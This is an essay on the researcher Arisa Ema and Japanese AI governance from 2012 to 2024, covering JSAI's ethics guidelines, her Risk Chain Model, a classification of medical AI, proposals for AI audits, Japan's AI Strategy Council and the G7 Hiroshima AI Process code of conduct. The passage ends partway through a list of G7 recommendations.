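# Arisa Ema on Japanese AI governance and the Hiroshima AI Process

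## Ema's path into AI ethics and Japan's first AI principles, 2012 to 2019

Arisa Ema (江間有沙) is a researcher at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government, the United Nations and the OECD on artificial intelligence. Her field is science and technology studies, which examines how values, institutions and interests shape technology and how technology changes social life. She received her doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2012 with a dissertation on the conflict between security and privacy and on public attitudes to surveillance technologies. According to her curriculum vitae, she then spent three years at Kyoto University's Hakubi Center before returning to the University of Tokyo in April 2015. Her posts there have been in a programme that trains science communicators, at the Policy Alternatives Research Institute, at the Institute for Future Initiatives from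 April 2019, and at Tokyo College since November 2023.

Since January 2017 she has also been a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute. Most of the center's work is technical, but it has a group on AI in society. The group's director, 橋田 (2022), wrote in *社会における人工知能研究グループの活動紹介* that its task is to understand and improve the relation between AI and society, rather than to develop AI itself. According to her Tokyo College profile, Ema's own research is based on the conviction that information technology takes on the biases of its designers and their society, and so reproduces existing power relations. She later worked on the Risk Chain Model, a method for tracing the risks of an AI service, and served on the government's AI Strategy Council and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

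Japan has governed AI largely through soft law, meaning rules that the state does not enforce, such as guidelines, industry standards and codes of conduct. A company may follow these rules to protect its reputation, because its customers expect it to, or because a business partner has written them into a contract. The committees on which Ema sat up to 2019 all produced soft law, as did the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023 to agree on international principles for advanced AI. Without state enforcement, the effect of such rules depends heavily on whether the people they concern recognise their own interests in them. Ema's early research was mostly about who those people are and how much their views differ.

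### A journal cover and a study group

Ema traces her entry into AI ethics to a journal cover. In January 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) relaunched its journal under the title *Artificial Intelligence*, with a cover that showed a robot in the form of a young woman, drawn in the style of an animated film, cleaning a room. JSAI said the figure represented a vacuum cleaner in human form. In her Carnegie Council talk, *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, she recalled that feminists attacked the image, that the dispute spread through social networks and reached the BBC, and that critics took the cover as proof that Japan's AI researchers gave no thought to gender.

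The journal sold only 3,000 to 3,500 copies, according to Digital Journal, and JSAI had picked the design from about 100 ideas. The journal's editors denied intending to discriminate, but conceded that the drawing left "room for the interpretation that women should clean" and regretted that a public academic body had not thought the matter through. They also pointed out that AI is hard to draw because it has no physical form.

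JSAI set up an ethics committee that year. Ema and several colleagues founded a separate interdisciplinary group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), to discuss new questions about AI and society. In 2020 she told the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada) that the cover had prompted both. AIR later wrote a technology assessment for the library of the National Diet, Japan's parliament. Ema, Hirotaka Osawa, Hiromitsu Hattori and Naonori Akiya presented *Ethics and Social Responsibility*, a case study of the cover, at a 2015 conference on human-computer interaction. Osawa, Hattori and Akiya were also among her co-authors on her two main empirical papers of the following years.

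### How far would people trust a machine?

AIR's first large project was a survey run jointly with RISTEX, a Japanese funder of research on science and society. Ema wanted to know how people expected to divide work with machines over the next ten years. Other surveys of the time asked experts when machines would equal humans. In *人と機械の関係性* ("Relationships between humans and machines", 2016), Ema objected that this question treats technology as if it develops on its own, and ignores how society shapes it. The questionnaire used the term "intelligent machines and systems" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term meant services that detect a person's condition or wishes and act on them in advance, such as self-driving cars, automated health checks and scheduling assistants on a phone.

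Respondents considered eight areas of life: driving, child care, elder care, life decisions such as jobs and marriage, health management, creative work, disaster prevention and military activity. For each they chose one of five answers:

- only humans should do it;
- humans should lead and use the machine as a tool;
- the machine should lead under human supervision;
- people should rely on the machine almost completely;
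- don't know.

The first round ran from 1 to 7 December 2015. The team recruited specialists through the mailing lists of academic societies, a Facebook group, leaflets at a symposium and the Japanese association of science fiction writers. It also bought a panel of 500 members of the public, half of them women, from a survey company. The team included science fiction writers because many AI researchers have said that the genre influenced their work, and Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) argued in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* that a survey of the people who shape AI could not leave these writers out. A second round, from 1 to 14 February 2016, added 500 people from professions that the first had missed.

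| Round | Group | Respondents | Men | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI researchers | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| 1 | Social scientists and humanities scholars | 112 | 77% | 82% |
| 1 | Policy makers and research funders | 79 | 86% | 82% |
| 1 | Science fiction and other creative workers | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| 1 | Other scientists, engineers and doctors | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| 1 | General public | 500 | 50% | 6% |
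| 2 | AI researchers in companies | 150 | 94% | 8% |
| 2 | Legal professions | 150 | 85% | 12% |
| 2 | Civil servants and think tanks | 100 | 94% | 12% |
| 2 | Media | 50 | 56% | 2% |
| 2 | Religious professions | 50 | 90% | 18% |

The groups disagreed most about driving. About one in ten members of the public would leave it almost entirely to the machine, compared with about four in ten AI researchers and creative workers. The public chose "only humans" more often than any other group in all eight areas. Across the groups, people were most willing to hand over driving, disaster prevention and military activity, and least willing to hand over life decisions and creative work. People who wanted a machine often gave the same reasons as people who wanted a human, such as fewer mistakes and greater reliability.

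In *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) interpret the pattern to mean that respondents welcomed machines in matters that need a social consensus but wanted to stay in charge of personal decisions. This is plausible, but respondents may also have welcomed machines in driving, disasters and war because machines can take people out of physical danger there. The questionnaire could not separate the two explanations.

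Two further results did not fit well with the survey's starting point, "responsible research and innovation", a European approach under which researchers involve the public and other affected groups from a project's early stages. Respondents most often said that the time to consider ethical, legal and social questions was the practical phase, when a technology comes into use, rather than the phase of ideas or basic research. The public was also the group least interested in helping to evaluate the effects of intelligent machines. AI researchers tended to think that experts should set the direction of research, and were rather reluctant to share their expertise with other communities, while social scientists leaned the other way. These answers suggest that few AI researchers or members of the public were willing to join the dialogue Ema wanted.

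The survey is decent evidence that professional communities in Japan started from different assumptions, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of Japanese AI researchers who held a particular view. Only 64 of the roughly 4,300 people on JSAI's mailing list replied, and people with strong views about AI were presumably more likely to respond. Of the 822 specialists who answered in the first round, which the survey team described as preliminary, 464 came from a single network of science and technology experts. The groups also differed in more than profession. The AI researchers were nearly all men with graduate degrees, unlike the public panel, so some of the gap on driving may come from sex or education. Between 10% and 15% of the public answered "don't know", compared with at most 5% in the professional groups, and the published averages exclude those answers.

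### Guidelines for researchers, and a case they did not prevent

By June 2016 Ema was one of nine members of JSAI's ethics committee, alongside computer scientists, a consultant, a science writer and the novelist Satoshi Hase. The cover had prompted the committee's creation, but its stated concerns were now different. In JSAI's 2016 slides, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは*, the committee warned that during an AI boom someone outside the research community might issue "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that these would become a tool of politics or marketing. It concluded that researchers needed a public voice. It proposed a code of ethics for researchers as one way to provide that voice, and asked people whether this was a good idea. The first Japanese guidelines therefore had a defensive motive as well as an ethical one, because the profession wanted to write its rules before others did.

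JSAI published its Ethical Guidelines in February 2017. Slides posted by Japan's Ministry of Finance list the titles of the first eight articles, which cover contribution to humanity; obedience to laws and regulations; respect for others' privacy; fairness; security; integrity; accountability and social responsibility; and communication with society and self-development. These are duties of JSAI's members, and most would suit any engineering profession. The ninth and last article is unusual because it requires an AI itself to follow the guidelines, as JSAI's members must, if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society.

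No AI system in 2017 could accept a duty, so in practice the ninth article applied to the people who built such systems. The background Ema described to APF Canada makes the article easier to understand. Many senior Japanese AI researchers entered the field during the 1980s boom, when it was heavily concerned with philosophical questions about human intelligence, and Japanese comics and animation have long shown robots as part of society.

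In December 2016 the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, issued the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations on autonomous and intelligent systems. Participants at workshops in Japan discussed that version between 21 April and 3 May 2017, and the second version in February and March 2018. Japanese researchers were commenting on this international text in the same months that their own society and government were producing national ones.

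A paper at JSAI's own 2017 annual conference soon posed a hard case for the JSAI guidelines. *ドメインにより意味が変化する単語に着目した猥褻な表現のフィルタリング*, by Omi, Nishihara and Yamanishi, presented work towards a filter that would shield minors from sexual text. Ordinary filters look for forbidden words and miss metaphors and euphemisms. The three researchers took the ten top-ranked adults-only stories from one week in October 2016 on pixiv, a Japanese site where amateurs share drawings and fiction. They cut the stories into 7,009 sentences, and one of the researchers judged 3,199 of them obscene and sorted these by hand. Two-thirds of the obscene sentences contained no sexual expression, direct or indirect, and were obscene only because of their context. This finding is useful for building filters, but the paper also printed each story's web address and its writer's pen name, quoted sentences from the stories,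 and placed the whole under the heading of information harmful to the young.

The paper angered people online, and a group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers that included Ema used it as a case study. The argument on the researchers' side was that anyone can read fan fiction on a public website, and Osawa, Ema and colleagues (2018) noted in *It's Public, and also Private* how easily such text lets scholars study human activity. Scholarly custom also supported the researchers, since authors are supposed to name the source of any text they quote. For the fan writers, most of whom the group took to be women, the stories belonged to a sensitive part of life even though strangers could read them. Posting for fellow fans did not clearly mean they had agreed to appear in a table of obscene material at an engineering conference.

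*Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power* (Ema, Komatani and colleagues, 2019) extended the earlier analysis of privacy to include property and power. It described the fan fiction writers as a vulnerable community with a weak legal position, whose rights the researchers had infringed without noticing. Fan fiction usually borrows characters that someone else owns, so its writers take a risk when they publicly assert their own rights. The researchers had the backing of a university and a learned society. On this view, asking whether the stories were "public" is too narrow, because publication carries very different risks for the two sides.

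Ema and her co-authors also wanted the case to change the instructions JSAI gives to people who submit papers. JSAI's conference rules, *人工知能学会全国大会における投稿論文を執筆する際に注意すべき事項*, now tell authors to respect copyright, reputation and privacy, to take steps to prevent readers from identifying living individuals, and to weigh the academic need for any detail about a person and consider anonymising it. They also tell authors to cite the source of any quotation, so each author must still settle the tension between citing sources and protecting privacy that was central to the dispute. The rules do not mention the fan fiction paper, and its link to them is likely but not certain.

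The episode is a small-scale example of soft law. JSAI had published an article on respect for the privacy of others in the same year, but it did not stop the paper. The principle was too general to settle whether the authors should print a pen name. A submission rule settles that question, or at least forces authors to consider it, and a conference can reject a paper that ignores the rule.

### The state's first texts

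The government had begun with diplomacy. 上河辺, in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a survey for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, dates the start to April 2016, when G7 ministers for information and communications met in Takamatsu and Japan's communications minister proposed that they draw up guidelines for AI research and development. In October the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened an expert conference on the subject, which produced two documents:

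- The *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussion* (July 2017) set out principles for developers, among them transparency, controllability and safety. The title is accurate. Japan offered the text as material for talks with other countries, and nobody was obliged to follow it. Ema has said that she was a member of the ministry committee that developed it.
- The *AI Utilization Guidelines* (August 2019) turned to the other end of the chain and served as a handbook for companies that provide AI services or use them in their business.

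The Cabinet Office formed a council in 2018, with Ema among its members, and in March 2019 the government as a whole adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The document starts from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then sets out seven principles, which cover human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The principles are addressed to society at large, and companies and ministries are left to work out how each one applies to a particular product.

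Japan presented the Social Principles to the G20, which it chaired that year. The G20 ministers agreed on non-binding AI principles, but drew them from the OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI, not from the Japanese document. Japan's early start seems to have helped it take part in the discussion more than it helped it control the wording.

Ema criticised the council even though she was a member. She told APF Canada that women made up only 13.8% of the people who wrote the Social Principles, against 43.1% of the group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. She also found that public interest in AI in Japan centred on economic innovation, and that attention to inclusion and sustainability was still weak, although the Social Principles count both among their basic values. She put this down to Japanese society more than to AI, and noted that Japan ranked last in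 the G7 on the Global Gender Gap Report for 2020. Her complaint follows from the concerns raised by the 2014 cover. The council had endorsed inclusion without achieving it in its own membership, and the principles were voluntary, so they did not require it to.

By Ema's account, two scandals in the second half of 2019 brought AI ethics to a wider public. In August it emerged that a recruitment company had been selling data about users and students to client firms. In November a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo, who also ran an AI company, posted racist remarks about the company's hiring and then claimed that machine learning had generated them. Three academic communities in machine learning responded in December with a joint statement, another piece of soft law. It described machine learning as only a tool to assist human decisions, which ruled out the professor's excuse,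 and committed researchers to work for fairness.

Ema's book of the same year, *AI社会の歩き方* ("A traveler's guide to the AI society"), is subtitled "How should we deal with AI?" She has described it as an introduction to how various stakeholders talk about AI in their own words. The book applies the method of the 2015 survey for general readers. People who disagree about AI often mean different things by the term, so readers need to know who is speaking and from what position to follow the debate. In her statement of purpose at Tokyo College, she likewise argues that anyone who hopes to get along with a new technology must first consider "what kind of society we want to live in".

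## Turning principles into risk analysis, guidelines and audits, 2020 to 2023

By 2023 Japan had its Social Principles, and Sony, Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data had written their own AI principles. In a March 2023 working paper, *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* ("Challenges and prospects for AI governance"), Ema wrote that people broadly agreed on the problems but often lacked concrete solutions, and she set out three challenges.

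Governments and industry bodies had produced so many risk frameworks, assessment forms and testing tools that companies trying to put principles into practice did not know which to follow. Many Japanese companies sell to other companies, so a long chain of firms may separate the developer of an AI model from the person who uses it. If every customer demands a different governance method, the supplier has to repeat the same work. Demands for internal auditors and complaint desks also favour large firms over start-ups. Ema therefore wanted interoperability between frameworks, so that countries and companies could keep different rules that were comparable and worked together.

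Her second challenge is how to divide work between people and machines, which depends on the field. The third is a clash between two engineering cultures. Software makers treat a product as a permanent test version and fix faults after release, while engineers in medicine and transport test for years before releasing anything to the public.

### Tracing a risk through a service

Ema had been working on the first challenge since at least 2020, when she and Takashi Matsumoto published *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020). Matsumoto worked at both the University of Tokyo and the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu. They were sceptical of checklists, such as a European Commission pilot list with 129 items, because a company that works through a long list may lose sight of the few risks that matter for its own service. They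 also pointed out that an unfair decision can come from the data, the algorithm or the prejudice of the person who reads the output. Google may control most of these steps itself, but in Japan different companies often supply the data, the model and the service.

The model borrows an idea from accounting. To catch fictitious sales, a company checks the customer's credit when an order arrives, confirms the delivery, has the customer inspect the goods, and later checks the unpaid balance. Any one of these checks may fail, but a fraud has to get past all four. Matsumoto and Ema wanted the same stepwise reduction of risk for AI services. They took the main terms from ten sets of guidelines and sorted them into 38 components in three layers:

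- The AI system layer has 13 components, which cover the model, its data, the surrounding application and the system environment.
- The service provider layer has 15, which cover the provider's code of conduct, its operations and its communication with users.
- The user layer has 10, which cover what users understand, what they do and the environment they work in.

This sorting separates duties that a principle tends to combine. For example, it divides "explainability" into "interpretability", meaning that the model can output the basis of its decision, and "understandability", meaning that the provider explains that basis in terms a person can follow.

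A team from technology, legal affairs, sales and other departments starts by writing risk scenarios, using guidelines and past incidents as prompts. It ranks the scenarios by impact and likelihood. For each important scenario, it picks the components that the risk passes through and connects them with a line in the order the problems would appear. This line, called the risk chain, can branch and can start with the user instead of the technology. The team then looks for controls along the chain and chooses the ones that reduce the risk most for a reasonable cost, which need not cover every link.

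Matsumoto and Ema use the example of a fictional global employer, Company A, which screens job applications with AI. The company trains a model on past applications and their outcomes. A recruiter loads a new application, sees "pass" or "fail" with the keywords that influenced the result highlighted, and makes a decision that the head of personnel must approve. The model retrains every day, but the company does not release the new version automatically if its accuracy in testing falls below 70%.

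The two researchers wrote seven scenarios for this service. In the first, the AI makes wrong predictions for people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. They asked what could go wrong in preventing, detecting and responding to this, and arrived at a chain of 11 links.

| Layer | Component | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Data balance | Skewed data prevent fair judgement | Adjust the training data, for example the ratio of men to women |
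| AI system | Generalization | The algorithm is biased | Remove inputs such as gender and nationality |
| AI system | Interpretability | Nobody knows the basis of a decision | Have the model show which features mattered |
| AI system | Traceability | Nobody can check decisions later | Keep the grounds for decisions and comparisons between groups |
| Provider | Fairness | Recruiters apply different standards | List the fairness concerns and circulate them |
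| Provider | Transparency | A tendency against one group stays hidden | Disclose the tendency to recruiters |
| Provider | Consensus | Recruiters do not know what to watch for | Agree on accuracy, precautions and responsibilities |
| User | Human autonomy | Recruiters rely too much on the AI | Decide not to rely on it excessively |
| User | Expectation | Recruiters are unaware of the tendency | Confirm the accuracy and the provider's warnings |
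| User | Controllability | No clear process corrects a biased decision | Settle who has the authority to decide |
| User | Proper use | The final selection is unfair | Check for discrimination before deciding |

The example shows that a better model would solve only part of the problem. A recruiter's decision "not to rely excessively on AI" is a good intention, but the company has no obvious way to verify it. Removing gender from the inputs also may not help much if other words in an application reveal it.

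Company A's measure of success is a bigger problem. It is the share of applicants passing the screening who eventually receive a job offer, and the target is 70%. The company does not measure how many good applicants the AI turned away, who are the people discrimination would harm, because too few rejected applicants go on to an interview. Comparing results between groups, as the traceability control requires, could reveal a gap in pass rates, but it would not show whether the rejected applicants were suitable.

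The chain also leaves out the applicants, because its "users" are the recruiters. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (2021), a practical guide to the method, expands the same case and ends by assigning tasks. Management sets the fairness policy, the IT department keeps logs, and recruiters make the final decision. Applicants appear as "data providers" with no role, and the guide includes no way for them to contest a result.

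The method relies heavily on the judgement of the team using it, which chooses the scenarios, ranks them, draws the lines and decides how much risk to accept. Company A had seven scenarios in the 2020 paper and 16 in the 2021 guide, although the service was essentially the same. Matsumoto and Ema acknowledged that they still had to systematise the ways of deriving scenarios and connecting chains, and planned to do so through further cases. According to Ema's slides, *AIガバナンス 原則から実践へ* ("AI governance: from principles to practice"), the project had published six cases by July 2021, including an unstaffed convenience store, a drone that inspects power lines and a system that estimates the risk of reoffending.

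The electronics company NEC, a research partner of the university since 2021, tried the method in staff training between April and July 2022. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (Ito and Ito, 2024) describes four workshops in which four students, in two teams, analysed hypothetical AI services. In interviews afterwards, the students said the method had helped them notice risks they would otherwise have missed and had shown them why the parties need to agree on their roles. This is modest evidence that the method is useful for discussion. The trial had no comparison group and did not involve a live service, so it does not show whether the method reduces harm. Showing that would require following real services with and without the method, which neither the NEC trial nor the published hiring case does.

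### Dividing the work between doctor and AI

Ema addressed her second challenge through medicine. From January 2019, she and two colleagues, the journalist Katsue Nagakura and the health policy researcher Takanori Fujita, ran seminars with doctors, developers and officials. *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2020) sorts medical AI into six types. Their fuller Japanese text, *医療 AI ソフトウェアシステムの開発と実装を推進するためのタイプ分類の提案* (2020), defines each type by its technical requirements and its likely effects on medical staff and patients.

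| Type | What the AI does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps to collect or enter patient information, for example by voice | Examines, diagnoses and treats as before |
| B | Gives a second opinion, for example by marking possible aneurysms on a brain scan | Judges first and independently, then uses the AI to catch oversights |
| C | Analyses first, for example by rating a polyp during an endoscopy | Interprets the AI's analysis with specialist knowledge |
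| D | Analyses first, as in type C | Acts on the analysis without specialist knowledge of the field |
| E | Diagnoses or prescribes at a fixed place such as a pharmacy | Is absent; other medical staff receive the result |
| F | Diagnoses or prescribes anywhere, for example through a phone app | Is absent; the patient receives the result directly |

The same software can belong to different types, depending on how it is used. An endoscopy system is type B if it double-checks a doctor's finding and type C if it points out a suspected cancer during the examination. A type B system can be useful even if it is not very accurate, but its interface must let the doctor form a view without the AI's influence. A type C system must be roughly as accurate as an experienced specialist, because the doctor starts from its analysis.

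Japan's health ministry had settled the question of responsibility in a December 2018 notice. *Questionnaire Survey Investigating Trust in Medical AI* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2020) summarises the notice: "physicians are responsible for decision making when using AI-assisted diagnosis". The three researchers read this as allowing types A to C and ruling out types D to F.

In type D, a doctor is present and could formally take responsibility, but lacks the specialist knowledge to judge whether the AI is right. Ema and her colleagues place type D beside E and F, which suggests that they class it as automation for this reason. They note that types B and C can also influence a doctor's judgement, so a rule that makes the doctor responsible for every decision does not guarantee that the doctor exercises independent control.

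The three researchers chose the word "types" over "levels", the term used for self-driving cars, after medical staff told them to avoid any suggestion that full automation was the goal. Each type is supposed to stand on its own, but the researchers are not entirely consistent about this. They also predict that type B will serve only for a transitional period and argue that truly patient-centred medicine will need types D to F. The classification is useful for exposing disagreements about who does what, but it does not establish who should pay when a type E or F system harms a patient. The researchers left trust and responsibility to future reforms.

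### Guidelines that expect revision

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published AI governance guidelines for companies in general on 9 July 2021 and an updated version in January 2022. Takuya Izumi, the official who led the drafting, explained them at a Hitachi forum in October 2021. The guidelines have no legal force. The ministry set out 14 action targets, with invented examples of how a company might meet each one, and hoped that firms along a supply chain would use them as a common language.

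The guidelines apply agile governance, which means setting goals and revising the rules often as technology changes, instead of fixing detailed requirements in advance. A company goes through two connected loops:

1. It studies the benefits and risks of its AI, public attitudes and its own experience, and then sets its goals.
2. It builds a management system, runs it, monitors the results and evaluates whether the system works. When circumstances change, it returns to the first step and reconsiders the goals themselves.

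The main task in the second loop is to measure the gap between the company's AI and its goals. Izumi said that people who do not develop or operate the system should take part, and that a gap alone is no reason to stop a product, because the measurement is meant to prompt improvement. Some targets are even less strict, and a company that sets no goals, seeks no outside opinion or discloses nothing can record its reasons instead. Hitachi described its own version, which had an ethics team, an advisory board of outsiders, risk checks at the planning stage and a review about every six months.

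Ema's working paper lists the guidelines among the non-binding tools then available to companies, and treats agile governance as a response to her third challenge. She supported the basic idea but saw two limits. Software development habits may not suit fields where people trust a technology because its makers are cautious, and constant retraining can make an AI worse if nobody has time to check the new data. Similarly, companies cannot realistically keep up with constantly changing laws and standards. She concluded that non-binding frameworks were one solution.

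This argument about speed is reasonable, but it does not address companies that do not want to cooperate. Ema warned in the same paper that a firm might undercut its rivals by ignoring the values in AI principles, or avoid a slow inspection by claiming that its product contained no AI. A voluntary guideline gives the authorities little power over such firms.

She also gave an example of the compromises behind such texts. Ahead of the 2023 G7 summit, her project interviewed nearly 40 experts and held a workshop for about 30 people on 6 and 7 March. After the participants had broadly agreed on recommendations, they inserted the phrase "as far as possible" (可能な限り) in two places. Ema saw this as reflecting the fact that no country or organisation can impose its standards on the others. The phrase also leaves each party to judge for itself what is possible.

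In May 2023 the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, published a template on employees' use of generative AI at work, which organisations can copy and adapt. One part covers what staff type into a service, such as personal data, trade secrets and other people's copyrighted work. Another covers what they do with the output, which may be false, infringe someone's rights or have no copyright protection. The template is narrower than the ministry's guidelines and much easier to apply, because an employee can check a prompt against it before sending it. Ema already had links with the association. Members of its public affairs committee had commented on the Risk Chain Model in 2020, and her working paper cites the association's 2021 study of AI governance when discussing start-ups' limited resources.

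Ema also wrote an illustrated introduction for general readers, *絵と図でわかるAIと社会* ("AI and society in pictures and diagrams", 2021), on the relation between the technology and the people who live with it. She cites the book in the working paper to support her view that AI governance is a debate about values and that many kinds of people must keep taking part in it. In her slides, she gives another reason to involve the public early, David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it, and by then the technology is hard to control.

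### Who checks the companies?

Under the ministry's guidelines, a company largely judges itself. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a recommendation published by the Institute for Future Initiatives in October 2023, addresses the objection that voluntary principles do not deal with risk sufficiently and that AI needs independent audits. A study group in Ema's AI Governance Project wrote it, so it records a shared position. The institute's accompanying slides explain that it covers audits of AI services, not accountants' use of AI in their own audits.

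The project's earlier work suggests who might audit what. In the 2021 guide to the Risk Chain Model, Company A's hiring department monitors the model's performance, and its internal auditors examine the system. In her slides, Ema assigned audits, standards and insurance to the private sector and industry associations, and accident inquiries and whistleblower protection to public bodies. Matsumoto and Ema had also suggested in 2020 that services in high-risk areas such as transport, medical care and public institutions might need third-party evaluation. Outside auditors are more independent than internal auditors because they don't work for the company they are checking, but they usually can't see as much of the system and have to rely on the company for data and records.

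The study group made three proposals:

- design the institutions that AI audits need;
- train people to carry them out;
- update the audits as the technology advances.

Company A shows why the last one is difficult. Its hiring model retrains every day, so the model an auditor approves on Monday may differ from the one in use on Friday. The company stores a year of past versions, which would at least let an auditor reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant. The proposals mainly concern AI that recognises or predicts things, and the group discussed generative AI separately at the end.

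Audits would also create business for the firms that sell them. The University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* page lists Deloitte Tohmatsu Group among the project's collaborators, although the study group stated that its opinions were not those of its members' employers. New York City, whose debate on hiring software Ema cited in her working paper, required employers by law to obtain a bias audit before using certain automated tools. The Japanese recommendation created no such duty, so a company could still decide whether to hire an auditor and whether to share the findings.

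## Advice on generative AI, soft law and the Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 to 2024

When the audit recommendation appeared in October 2023, heads of government were discussing how much to leave to companies in governing generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video. Ema took part in that debate as a member of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council and as rapporteur for two recommendations to the G7 from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives.

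### The AI Strategy Council

The Japanese government launched the AI Strategy Council in May 2023 by reorganising an earlier council, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The other members were Ema, a second engineering professor, a lawyer, a scholar of the information society, and the heads of Sony's research company, an internet infrastructure company and an agency for creative artists. Ema was the only woman among the eight, a share close to the one she had criticised on the 2019 council.

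The first meeting, on 11 May, lasted 40 minutes. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the ministries to work quickly on the potential and risks of AI, and wanted the council's discussions to inform national strategy and international rules. The council's minutes (AI戦略会議, 2023) summarise the members' remarks without naming the speakers. One member said the debate about AI was about social values and wanted the public to help decide what kind of society to live in. Ema has used almost the same words under her own name, but the minutes do not show whether she was the speaker.

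On 26 May, in the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, the members asked developers, providers and users to assess their own risks first. They advised the government to apply existing law wherever it fits and to look at other countries' solutions where it does not. They listed seven concerns: leaks of confidential or personal data, crime becoming easier, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. They also asked the government to consider revising its existing AI guidelines.

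### What the G7 agreed

G7 leaders created the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and officials planned their first working meeting for 30 May, as Komiya (2023) reported for Reuters in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. On 30 October, G7 leaders welcomed 11 Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each principle is one sentence, and the code explains what developers should do to follow it.

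The 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* fall into four groups:

- Safety and security: find and reduce risks before and during release (action 1), deal with weaknesses and misuse afterwards (2), and protect the system against theft and insiders (6).
- Openness: report what a system can and cannot do (3), share information about incidents (4), disclose policies for managing risk (5), and help people to recognise AI-generated content (7).
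- Wider benefits: put priority on safety research (8) and on problems such as climate and health (9), and support international technical standards (10).
- Data: manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property (11).

The first action, which is the most detailed, calls for internal and independent external testing, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers should pay attention to whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, interfere with critical infrastructure or copy itself. The listed risks also include bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

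On 1 December the G7's digital ministers extended the principles to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeats the 11 principles, to be followed where relevant, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. The ministers combined the principles, the code, an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects into a Comprehensive Policy Framework.

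Matsuo told the Government of Japan (2024) that agreeing on this much detail was a great achievement, and he stressed that it had taken only seven months. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University law professor, and Socol de la Osa called the framework a promising signal of international alignment. However, the code is voluntary, and many of its actions apply only "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". The G7 governments presented it as guidance to use while they develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They also promised tools for monitoring whether companies follow the code, which led to the OECD's reporting framework in 2025.

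### Doubts inside the council

The AI Strategy Council discussed the new code on 7 November 2023, again for 40 minutes. Officials had suggested outside audits and certification as ways to make companies follow it. According to the minutes of AI戦略会議 (2023), one member supported the idea but warned against expecting much from it. Companies holding Japan's "Privacy Mark", a certificate for handling personal data well, had recently had incidents. An audit may not settle whether a system is fair, and its result goes out of date as the system learns. The member feared that people would see a certificate as a general seal of approval, and that rigid checklists would raise costs without improving safety.

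Another member pointed out that people were starting to connect AI tools to one another and pass the results on to customers. People who think of themselves as users can then become providers without noticing, which is a problem for any rule that gives users and providers different duties. A third member observed that the subsidiaries of foreign companies largely follow their head offices, so it was unclear how far they could meet Japanese requests for transparency, and thought that transparency might eventually need a law.

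The same member also complained that the Guiding Principles did not mention disinformation. The twelfth principle, which the ministers adopted three weeks later, does mention it, although nothing in the minutes connects the principle to the complaint.

### One set of guidelines for business

The council's request for revised guidelines led to the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) published on 19 April 2024. The guidelines merged the ministries' texts of 2017, 2019 and 2022 on research and development, use, and company governance. The draft drew 3,947 public comments in a month, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024).

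The guidelines have separate parts for AI developers, providers and business users, and a company reads the part that matches its role. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) lists ten principles for all three roles. Seven are mainly for each company to carry out: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three (literacy, fair competition and innovation) call for cooperation with society. Companies that work with advanced AI should also follow the 12 Hiroshima principles as far as these fit their role. An appendix gives practical methods and a checklist.

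The guidelines cover AI in general, whereas the Hiroshima texts cover only the most advanced systems. The guidelines leave out data providers and people who use AI outside work. They are voluntary, and the ministries revise them as the technology changes. Version 1.2 came out on 31 March 2026, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026).

### Two recommendations from the University of Tokyo

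Ema edited the first recommendation, which appeared in March 2023, before the summit. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023) asks the G7 to accept two foundations: AI should comply with human rights and democratic values, and those who apply AI principles should respect the institutions and culture of the place and field in question. It then proposes four actions for the G7:

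1. adopt international standards for assessing and managing risk;
2. support research on how people and AI should work together;
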